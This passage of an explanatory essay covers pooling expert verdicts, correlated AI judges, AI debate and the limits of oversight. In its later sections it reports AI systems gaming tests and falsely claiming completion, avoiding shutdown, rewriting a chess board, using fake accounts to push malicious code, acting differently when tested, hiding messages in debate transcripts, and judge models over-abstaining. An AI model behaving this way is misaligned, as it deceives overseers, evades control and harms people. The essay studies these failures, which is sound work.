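Multiplying the ratios assumes that the failures are independent, given the truth about the effect. In the believer's case, the ratio for one failure is

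(0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.50 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 0.54

If ten replicators fail, and the competence of each is a separate question, her odds go from 4 to 4 × 0.54¹⁰, or about 0.009. Her belief drops below 1 per cent. But suppose that one replicator fails ten times, and is either competent throughout or incompetent throughout:

P(ten nulls | effect real) = 0.50 × 0.10¹⁰ + 0.50 × 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.174

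P(ten nulls | no effect) = 0.50 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.50 × 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.474

The ratio for all ten failures together is now 0.37, so her belief falls only to about 0.60. Ten runs of one AI agent may be closer to the second case than the first.

An overseer can't assume that experts have already done this arithmetic. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* reports two studies in which researchers interpreted the results of four experiments. Only about 2 per cent of the researchers used Bayesian inference. *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021) tracked what research psychologists believed before and after four large replication projects. The psychologists changed their minds as much as they had predicted, but less than they should have under a Bayesian model if they trusted the results. There was no evidence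 that they became more critical of replications to protect their beliefs. Some may have doubted the replications, like the believer above, which would justify a smaller change.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

Favourable results can also share an error. Suppose ten papers support a claim, and each favourable result is three times as likely if the claim is true (0.90) as if it is false (0.30). If the papers are independent, the overseer can multiply:

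3¹⁰ = 59,049

Someone who gave the claim odds of 1 to 10 would now be almost certain of it.

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, such as the accuracy of a measuring technique, and that it has a 20 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, the technique produces favourable results with probability 0.90 whether or not the claim is true. The chance of ten favourable results is then

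claim true: 0.80 × 0.90¹⁰ + 0.20 × 0.90¹⁰ = 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.3487

claim false: 0.80 × 0.30¹⁰ + 0.20 × 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005 + 0.0697 ≈ 0.0697

The ratio is 0.3487 ÷ 0.0697, or about 5. Odds of 1 to 10 become 1 to 2, so the claim is still more likely false than true. Further papers of the same kind would add almost nothing:

| Favourable papers | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
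| 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.0 |

The ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5, however many papers there are. One more paper that used an unrelated technique would triple it to 15. A check that cut the chance of a false assumption from 20 per cent to 2 per cent would raise it to about 50. An overseer with a limited budget should therefore pay for the check before commissioning an eleventh paper of the same kind.

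For someone who started at odds of 1 to 10, the ten favourable results are also a reason to suspect the technique. By the same arithmetic, they raise the probability that the assumption is false from 20 to about 73 per cent.

The figure of 5 depends on how the technique fails. If a false assumption gave each test an independent 50% chance of a favourable result, ten in a row would be unlikely, and the ratio would be about 1,400. The danger is greatest when the shared error pushes every result in the same direction, as it would if agents had learned to produce results that reviewers like.

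Bowkis and colleagues suggest tracking shared errors with Bayesian belief networks, which analysts in engineering use to combine evidence about safety. Such a network is a diagram with an arrow from each assumption to every result that depends on it. The calculation above is a small example, with one assumption and ten results. A larger network could handle many overlapping assumptions, but only those that somebody has thought to include. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs won't reveal every link.

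### Counting experts' votes

So far, the overseer has been combining tests. Now suppose three experts read the dementia report and give the claim probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The usual ways of combining them give different answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accept, two to one |
| Average the probabilities | 0.68 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.78 |
| Multiply the odds, starting from even odds | 0.98 |

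The case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are better than chance and make independent mistakes, a larger panel is more likely to be right. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 ≈ 0.78

If all three always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 0.70. Between these extremes, a standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of n is worth when the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

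n(effective) = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven families, which judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation in the main test was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. A panel of any size with that correlation would be equivalent to at most 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. The "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so an error here means a disagreement with a human majority.

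More capable judges may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses. The errors of ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

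Hossain and colleagues caution that this number doesn't predict how accurate a panel will be. On one dataset, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models, although the mixed panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On another dataset, the mixed panel did better. The number matters most when an overseer treats votes as data. In one set of comparisons, the difference between two kinds of response was statistically significant in 79 per cent of samples when the researchers counted every judge's vote as a separate observation, but in 52 per cent when they counted each question once.

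### Averaging experts' probabilities

A vote ignores how sure each expert is. The simplest fix is to average their probabilities, which gives (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.20) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.68. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure, but not as a way of getting the most accurate answer from the experts' information.

Averaging log-odds is the main alternative. The odds on a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), so the experts' odds are 19, 9 and 0.25. The overseer averages their natural logarithms and converts the result back:

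(2.944 + 2.197 − 1.386) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.252

e^1.252 ≈ 3.50, and 3.50 ÷ 4.50 ≈ 0.78

Averaging the log-odds gives an expert who is close to certain more influence than a plain average does. If the third expert had said 0.001 instead of 0.20, the log-odds average would have dropped to 0.36, but the plain average only to 0.62. The extra influence is reasonable if the expert has decisive evidence, but harmful if he is overconfident.

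Dietrich and List explain that the choice between averaging and multiplying depends on whether the experts share their information. If all three read the same report, multiplying would count the same evidence three times. If each had run a separate study, their evidence should accumulate. Starting from even odds, the overseer would then multiply 19 × 9 × 0.25 to get odds of 42.75 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

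Forecasting researchers often choose something in between. They multiply the average log-odds by a number a, which pushes the pooled probability towards 0 or 1 if a is above 1. With a = 1.25, the pooled figure for the three experts is 0.83. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that this push should be smaller when experts share more information, and that sometimes the overseer should push the other way. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of highly skilled "superforecasters" needs little or no push, partly because they work in groups and already share much of their information. The average from AI graders that read the same paper after similar training probably needs little push too.

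None of these averages removes a bias that all the experts share. If a shared mistake tripled each expert's odds, it would also triple the pooled odds, from 3.5 to 10.5. The overseer would report 0.91 instead of 0.78 and could not detect the mistake from the three numbers alone.

### Estimating who is reliable

Perhaps the overseer should listen more to better judges. If judges are independent and judge i is right with probability rᵢ, the best weight for that judge's vote is

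wᵢ = ln(rᵢ ÷ (1 − rᵢ))

A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so one 90 per cent judge can outvote five 60 per cent judges.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate judges' reliability without an answer key. In outline, a statistician takes the majority's answers as a first guess, measures how often each judge departs from them, gives more weight to the judges who depart less often, and recalculates the answers. She repeats this until the results stop changing. The method can work well if the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If most of the judges share a bias, they will agree with one another and be rated as reliable, so a panel of nine believers in the aether and one doubter would give the doubter the lowest score.

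Kohli found that this method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, even when the weights came from the correct answers. Other statisticians model the shared bias directly. *CARE* (2026) estimates hidden factors that affect all the judges at once, such as a preference for long or formal answers. Kohli reports that it reduces errors by up to 25 per cent. However, a preference for a disputed method is harder to separate from good judgement than a preference for long answers, because experts disagree about whether it is a bias.

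Hossain and colleagues recommend testing several voting rules on a small set of examples with trusted answers and using whichever does best. No rule they tested worked best against every pattern of shared error. When they tried their selection method on eight sets of factual questions, it chose plain majority voting every time. Trusted answers are hard to get for a disputed scientific claim. From examples of settled controversies, such as the labelled cold fusion papers, the overseer would learn which judges agree with the field's past decisions.

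### Asking experts what other experts will say

A minority may know something that the majority doesn't. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) proposed a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. Answers score well if they are more common than people collectively predicted, and predictions score well if they are accurate. Under the model's assumptions, people expect to score highest by telling the truth, even if they think few others agree.

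Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same idea to choose an answer. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew the capital is Harrisburg said no, but expected to be in the minority. "No" was more popular than people had predicted, so the rule selected it.

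To see why this works, imagine that 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 per cent would say yes if it weren't. People know both figures, but not which case they are in, so they predict something in between, such as 75 per cent. The real share turns out to be 60 per cent. The two answers score

yes: ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) ≈ −0.22

no: ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) ≈ +0.47

The rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions, on topics including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. In the art questions, everyone knows that expensive paintings are rare, so each person leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once per voter. An average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but the majority of professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time.

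This could help an overseer if the experts who reject a claim know of a flaw that the others have overlooked. But Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may be misleading. In the 1880s nearly every physicist would have said that the aether existed and predicted that the others would too, so the rule would have produced the same answer.

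The rule also has a problem when experts disagree about what counts as confirmation, because its model requires them to agree on how answers relate to the truth, just as everyone in the example knew the figures of 90 and 60 per cent. Suppose 5 per cent of physicists believe in cold fusion and their colleagues predict 3 per cent. "Cold fusion is real" would be surprisingly popular, and the rule would select it, even though the result would show only that physicists had underestimated the number of believers.

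### A grade for each standard

All these methods produce one answer by assuming that experts disagree because of noise, differences in skill or private information. The two epidemiologists who read the report on the blood-pressure drug and dementia disagree about whether confirmation requires random assignment. An overseer could give the report a conditional grade, which states a verdict relative to a named standard. Both epidemiologists could accept the grade "confirmed if adjusting for recorded differences between patients is sufficient, and untested if random assignment is necessary".

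Conditional grades also locate the disagreement. Let w be the probability that the first standard is sound, meaning that adjustment really does remove the important differences between patients. Then

P(claim) = w × P(claim | standard sound) + (1 − w) × P(claim | standard unsound)

Suppose both epidemiologists put the two conditional probabilities at 0.90 and 0.30. The first trusts the adjustment (w = 0.9) and gets 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.84. The second doesn't (w = 0.2) and gets 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.42. Reporting only the average, 0.63, would hide that they disagree only about w.

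The overseer can then work out whether the value of w affects the decision. A funding agency that would pay for a trial of any drug with at least a 30 per cent chance of working can go ahead whatever w is. A regulator that needs an 80 per cent chance has to settle whether w is above 0.83, and should look for evidence on that instead of asking more experts for an overall verdict.

The survey *Opinion Pooling* covers another alternative to a single number, imprecise probabilities. In the simplest version, the overseer would report a range, here from 0.20 to 0.95. This avoids false precision, but it doesn't show why the experts differ or what evidence would lead them to agree.

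There are good arguments against conditional grades. Almost any claim is confirmed by some standard, and an AI agent that wanted a favourable grade could propose a lenient standard. A set of conditional grades also depends on which standards the overseer lists, just as the m-value depends on which analyses the overseer admits. Laudan's point applies to standards too, since they can all be defensible without being equally reasonable. The overseer could require anyone who proposes a standard to apply it to results they dislike as well, which would exclude many of the standards proposed as excuses, but not all of them.

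Readers may also drop the condition, so "confirmed if X-ray diffraction alone is sufficient" could easily become "confirmed" in a headline. Reporting a verdict under every standard quickly becomes unwieldy, since five yes-or-no questions about method allow 32 combinations. An overseer would have to report only the few that change the verdict.

The most serious objection is that somebody eventually has to act on the grades, and a developer training an AI on them needs one score per report. With conditional grades, the developer still has to choose w, but can do so openly, after the experts have judged the parts they agree on, and can recalculate every score if later evidence changes w. With a single pooled number, the developer would have to ask the experts again. An AI trained on such a score will probably still aim for whichever standard earns the most credit for the least work, so a high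 weight on adjusted health records would lead to many more studies of health records.

When experts share a standard and differ only because each has seen different evidence or makes occasional mistakes, combining their verdicts into a single number loses little information, and averaging log-odds is a reasonable default. The HERA experts' disagreements were mostly mild in this way. The 2004 cold fusion reviewers' verdicts, however, needed separate grades for the heat and for its cause.

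## Do debate and other oversight methods work when the judges disagree?

Averaging experts' verdicts, or grading a claim separately under each standard, helps only if the experts can follow the work, and much AI-generated research will be too long or too difficult for them. AI safety researchers have therefore proposed methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, mostly by breaking a question that nobody can judge into smaller ones that people can. But if experts disagree about a standard of confirmation, the disagreement tends to reappear in one of the smaller questions.

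### How debate and decomposition work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems, often copies of one model, argue for opposite answers to a question. A human judge picks the winner, and the developer trains the systems to win. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to attack.

The judge has to check only one small part of the argument. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for five levels, which makes 100,000 claims at the bottom. The opponent picks the weakest-looking of the first ten, the defender gives the ten claims that support it, and the opponent picks again. After five choices they reach a single claim at the bottom, such as one about a line of code or an instrument reading, and the judge checks it. If the defender's argument contains an error anywhere, an able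 opponent can lead the judge to it.

Task decomposition uses a similar tree. A person splits a question into parts, AI assistants answer them, and the person combines the answers. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2018, the developer then trains a new model to give the combined answers directly and uses it as the assistant for harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, AI assistants help people evaluate a more capable system, which is then trained on those evaluations.

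Debate and decomposition both break a question into smaller ones, and both need people to judge the smallest ones correctly. In debate that judgment decides who wins, and in decomposition it affects every answer built on it. People can easily judge correctly if the last question is whether 17 × 23 is 391.

### A debate about one of A-Lab's crystals

Two AI debaters could argue about whether A-Lab made its target compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. One would argue that it did, because the target's calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one. The other would reply that a known, disordered compound fits too. The judge could rerun both fits. The first debater would then have to show that X-rays can distinguish the two compounds, and it couldn't, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally.

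The debaters now agree on every measurement but still give opposite answers. One says that a laboratory should report success if it aimed for a predicted compound and got a matching pattern. The other says that chemists shouldn't report a new compound when a known one explains the data.

| Sub-question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the target's calculated pattern fit the data? | Rerunning the fit |
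| Does the known compound fit about as well? | Rerunning the fit with the other structure |
| Could X-rays tell the two apart? | Published data on how tin and antimony scatter X-rays |
| Which compound should a chemist report if both fit? | The judge's standard of confirmation |

A debate about A-Lab's magnesium–nickel oxide would have ended differently, because the ordered crystal should produce a peak that is missing from the data, and any judge could check for it.

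Even in the harder case, the debate narrows a broad argument about discovery to a disagreement about one rule. It also suggests that a measurement other than X-ray diffraction might settle the matter. But if somebody has to name a winner today, the result depends on which judge is available. Debaters trained to win would learn which rule most judges prefer and argue from it even when it gives the wrong answer.

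### A version of debate that allows for divided judges

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which human judgement can vary. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out step by step. The mathematics treats human judgement as a random source that answers "yes" to a given question with a fixed probability p, and assumes that each answer is independent of the others. The debaters work through a long chain of reasoning, and at each step:

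1. Debater A reports an estimate of p.
2. Debater B accepts the estimate or stops the debate and disputes it.
3. If B accepts, the debaters draw the result of that step at random, using A's estimate as the probability of "yes", and move on.
4. If B disputes the estimate, the judge collects r fresh answers to that one question and rules against A if their average differs from A's estimate by at least 1/(4d).

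If B never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate. The two constants are

d = 150K (rounded up) and r = 192d² log 100

where K limits how much small errors in the steps can change the final answer. If K is 1, then d is 150, A's estimate must be within about 1/600 of the judge's average, and r is about 20 million answers. Those constants make the proof work, and a practical version could be much looser. Still, to measure an evenly split opinion to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the judge would need about 380 independent answers. Few specialised questions have that many experts.

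This protocol still works when judges disagree. If 60 per cent of chemists would report the known compound, the honest estimate is 0.60. The debate then gives an accurate account of what chemists would say, but it doesn't establish what A-Lab made.

### What disputed grades do to training

Developers can use judges' verdicts to train a model as well as to check it. Suppose an AI agent can write reports by a careful method that deserves an average grade of 0.70, or by a quick one that deserves 0.60. If reviewers' grades vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error of the difference after n grades for each method is

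0.30 × √(2/n)

With ten grades for each method, the random error is 0.13, so the quick method could easily come out ahead by luck. With 1,000 grades each, the error falls to 0.013, and the careful method's advantage of 0.10 is clear. Random disagreement therefore makes training slower and more expensive, but does not push it in a particular direction.

A systematic grading error can make the worse method score higher. If all the reviewers overlook the same flaw in the quick method and grade it 0.15 too high, it earns 0.75 on average and beats the careful one. Collecting more grades doesn't correct this error, and it makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

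Disagreement over standards can produce the same average and spread of scores as random disagreement. Suppose half the reviewers accept the quick method's kind of evidence and give it 0.90, while the other half don't and give it 0.30. The average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.30, as in the first case. But if the developer happens to hire four lenient reviewers for every strict one, the average becomes 0.78, and training favours the quick method because of who is on the panel.

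A developer can tell random grading errors from disagreement about methods by having the same reviewers grade many reports. Random errors vary between reports, while a reviewer who rejects a method will keep rejecting it. Without that check, an agent that can guess who will review its work could learn to write for each reviewer's standard.

### Errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply this concern to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Under one proposed plan, each generation of AI agents would help test the next. This work would lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). An approved agent would then help assess its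 successor, so one bad assessment could affect all later ones.

Their argument doesn't require any agent to sabotage the research. It starts from the fact that researchers can't safely put a possibly dangerous AI in charge of something important to see what it does. They use substitutes instead, such as honesty tests or experiments on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much such an experiment reveals about a different, more capable system, and experts may disagree about that, or agree and be wrong.

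Training can make the resulting errors harder to find. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem passes review 30 per cent of the time, because it often ends without a result, while a subtly flawed shortcut passes 90 per cent of the time. An agent rewarded for passing review will learn to take the shortcut. Bowkis and colleagues point to signs of this in existing models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers could recognise this behaviour because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they would have more trouble with a question that has no agreed test.

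Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

The last part of the argument is that debate is poorly suited to catching when papers that rest on the same assumption are counted as independent evidence. Debate usually treats an argument as a chain of deductions in which one false step defeats the conclusion, but a safety assessment can be badly overconfident even if every paper in it is sound. Reading only a few key papers would simplify the problem, but the overseer would then have to trust whoever chose them, which might be an AI agent.

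In most sciences, later work would expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on that, because a dangerous system might already be in use by the time they discover that an assessment was wrong.

### How much easier do the parts have to be?

Bowkis and colleagues say that decomposition still helps as long as people can judge each part correctly more easily than the whole. They add that nobody yet knows how often this holds in alignment research.

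Splitting a report into smaller questions may help only if those questions are much easier to judge than the whole report. Suppose a reviewer judges a whole report correctly 60 per cent of the time, and the overseer splits it into five questions that must all be answered correctly. If the reviewer is right 95 per cent of the time on each question, and the mistakes are independent, all five answers will be correct 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, of the time. If the reviewer is right only 90 per cent of the time on each, the figure falls to 59 per cent, slightly worse than judging the whole report at once.

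In debate the judge has to settle only one claim, so the chances of error don't multiply in this way, but a debater chooses which claim that is. If a judge would be wrong about 5 per cent of the 100,000 claims in the earlier example, a dishonest opponent has 5,000 places to attack a sound argument. Asking more judges would help if the mistakes were random, but if they all share a mistaken standard, the opponent can exploit it every time. The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well debate will work.

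The main alternative is to train agents on related tasks that people can grade, such as predicting the results of past experiments, and hope that good judgement carries over to the harder tasks. Developers would still need a way to check whether it had. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring whether an oversight method helps non-specialists by practising on questions that only specialists can answer, though this works only where the specialists agree.

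### Experiments on human judges

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people checking an AI system that was usually right. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

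After talking to the model, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, but they would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted all its answers. Those who had read both arguments had no statistically significant advantage overall, but they were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, where oversight matters most.

In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply changed its answer in their favour. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that catching contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

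In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. Experts later judged that only about 40 per cent of the suggested points were likely to help.

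After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A reader who finds that three statements in an AI's answer are true may trust the fourth, even if the conclusion depends on it.

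Ten other people answered the same questions without seeing any AI output and, as a group, also got 73 per cent. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main study, though two others scored below 60. The group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer held people back, but the results suggest that an overseer should ask some experts to work on a question before they see the AI's conclusion.

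These results are less encouraging than those of Anthropic's 2022 study of scalable oversight, in which people working with a chatbot beat both unaided people and the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suspect that people did well by relying on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and accepting the chatbot's answer otherwise. That strategy will stop working once models know nearly everything their overseers do.

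### Has debate done better?

In experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, judges were more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for a single answer. But the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat.

A harder comparison for debate is "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers. Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared the two in 2024, using weaker AI models as judges, and found that debate did not consistently do better. It did better when the stronger model preferred the wrong answer and worse when it preferred the right one. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

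All these researchers needed questions with agreed answers to measure accuracy. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues came closer to real controversies by recruiting people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19. They found that debate between two AI systems led to more accurate verdicts than advice from one, which is good evidence that debate can help people whose prior beliefs bias them toward the wrong answer. But the researchers still needed an answer key, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the experts who would write the key disagree about what counts as confirmation.

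### AI judges that decline to decide

Some developers hope that AI agents can do the checking themselves. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* (2026) tests groups of agents that criticise scientific claims and try to refute them. The benchmark covers biomedical claims, artificial statistical experiments and judgements about whether an idea is new, and its main measure is the false discovery rate:

false claims accepted ÷ all claims accepted

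With this procedure, several of the five models tested mostly answered "uncertain" and did not accept many true claims. In many conditions they accepted no claims at all, so the false discovery rate was undefined (zero divided by zero).

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, while GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. If a model accepts every claim, its false discovery rate equals the share of false claims in the test, so the 0.75 probably reflects the mix of claims more than the model's judgement. Asking models to repeatedly revise their own work raised the false discovery rate for all of them. Newer models may do better, but an overseer who replaced one of these models with another could have gone from rejecting too many claims to accepting too many without changing the procedure.

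"Uncertain" can be the right verdict on a disputed claim, but a model may give it because the evidence is weak, because experts disagree about what counts as confirmation, or because it has learned that abstaining is safer than being wrong. The overseer needs to know which reason applies, since more data would help only if the evidence is weak.

### Honest debates that mislead

A judge can also reach the right verdict but come away with an unsupported belief. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins with true statements. But many other true statements would also have won, and this debater keeps choosing ones that suggest poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge never asked about the cause, and nobody disputed that explanation.

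They study a mathematical version using the step-by-step debate described above. Debater A adds a small bias Δ to every estimate, upwards or downwards depending on a hidden message. If Δ is below 1/(16d), or about 0.0004 when d is 150, it barely changes A's chance of winning. But over T steps, the information that the transcript reveals about the message grows at least in proportion to

Δ²T

until it reaches a limit set by how uncertain the message was to begin with. A debater who halves the bias to make it harder to notice can therefore make up for it with four times as many steps.

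The proposed remedy lets the opponent challenge a pattern of estimates as well as a single one. The judge averages A's deviations over the last W steps. Random errors mostly cancel but a steady bias remains, so the judge can detect biases of around 1/(d√W). In the version analysed, an honest debater with a true claim wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and a debater with a bias of that size or more wins less than 1 per cent of the time. However, the judge has to check many more steps.

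The proof concerns hidden information in a transcript and involved no human judges. Its remedy is hard to apply to a dispute about standards. The judge can measure bias in A's estimates because the protocol defines the right value for each, but nobody has defined the right mix of successful and failed observational studies to mention in a debate about the blood-pressure drug. A debater could describe every study accurately and still leave the judge with too much or too little trust in health records.

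### Chimpanzees and scheming

Researchers who study AI safety disagree about their own tests. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize research on AI scheming by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, so they take the risk seriously.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers and others took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange. Researchers had not decided beforehand what would count as language, or what they would expect to see if the animals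 were only signing for rewards.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming. Many relied on striking anecdotes, lacked suitable control conditions, had no clear theory of what scheming would look like, or described models as if they had human intentions. In one experiment, researchers told one model to answer questions about dangerous subjects incorrectly and another to answer them correctly. The first did worse. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions.

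In another group of experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to let itself be shut down. The model sometimes avoids shutdown, which looks like self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a harmless conflict, such as contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the model is just as inconsistent there, the shutdown result is weak evidence of a wish to survive.

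They acknowledge that some findings are stronger. OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of chess games against a powerful program, which is hard to explain as a bad move. They also do not argue that scheming is impossible. Their most important point for an overseer is that a small group of researchers with similar expectations wrote most of the papers, so a panel chosen from that group could share an error.

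Later incidents are harder to blame on invented stories, but people still disagree about how to interpret them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

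Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because the models recognised that they were being tested. Models would behave well in a test under either explanation, so repeating the test can't show which is right.

### The same conclusion for different reasons

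Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real-world example of decomposition. It divides its argument about catastrophic harm from misaligned models into eight main claims and splits some of these further. One claim is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence for this claim comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of the actual training, and alignment tests.

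The parts are easier to discuss than the whole, but most are still vague. Several are claims that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and experts could accept all the data but disagree about whether those words fit. The parts can also fail together. If models behave well because they recognise tests, both the alignment tests and much of the experience with earlier models become weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations.

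METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

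METR and Anthropic both concluded "low risk", but for different reasons, and a vote would have recorded only their agreement. An overseer deciding whether to approve the next model needs the reasons more than the verdict. If METR's reason is right, the conclusion may no longer hold once Anthropic trains a more capable model, even if nothing else changes. The conclusion might hold longer if Anthropic's case for its training and safeguards is right.

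Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. These terms of access limited the review, but they don't explain the disagreement about reasons, since both sides worked from the same document.

In a related case, evaluators had more access but were still uncertain. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave them extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought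 the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. They could share these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative for the acceleration assessment, so outside scientists can't easily judge how well they interpreted it.

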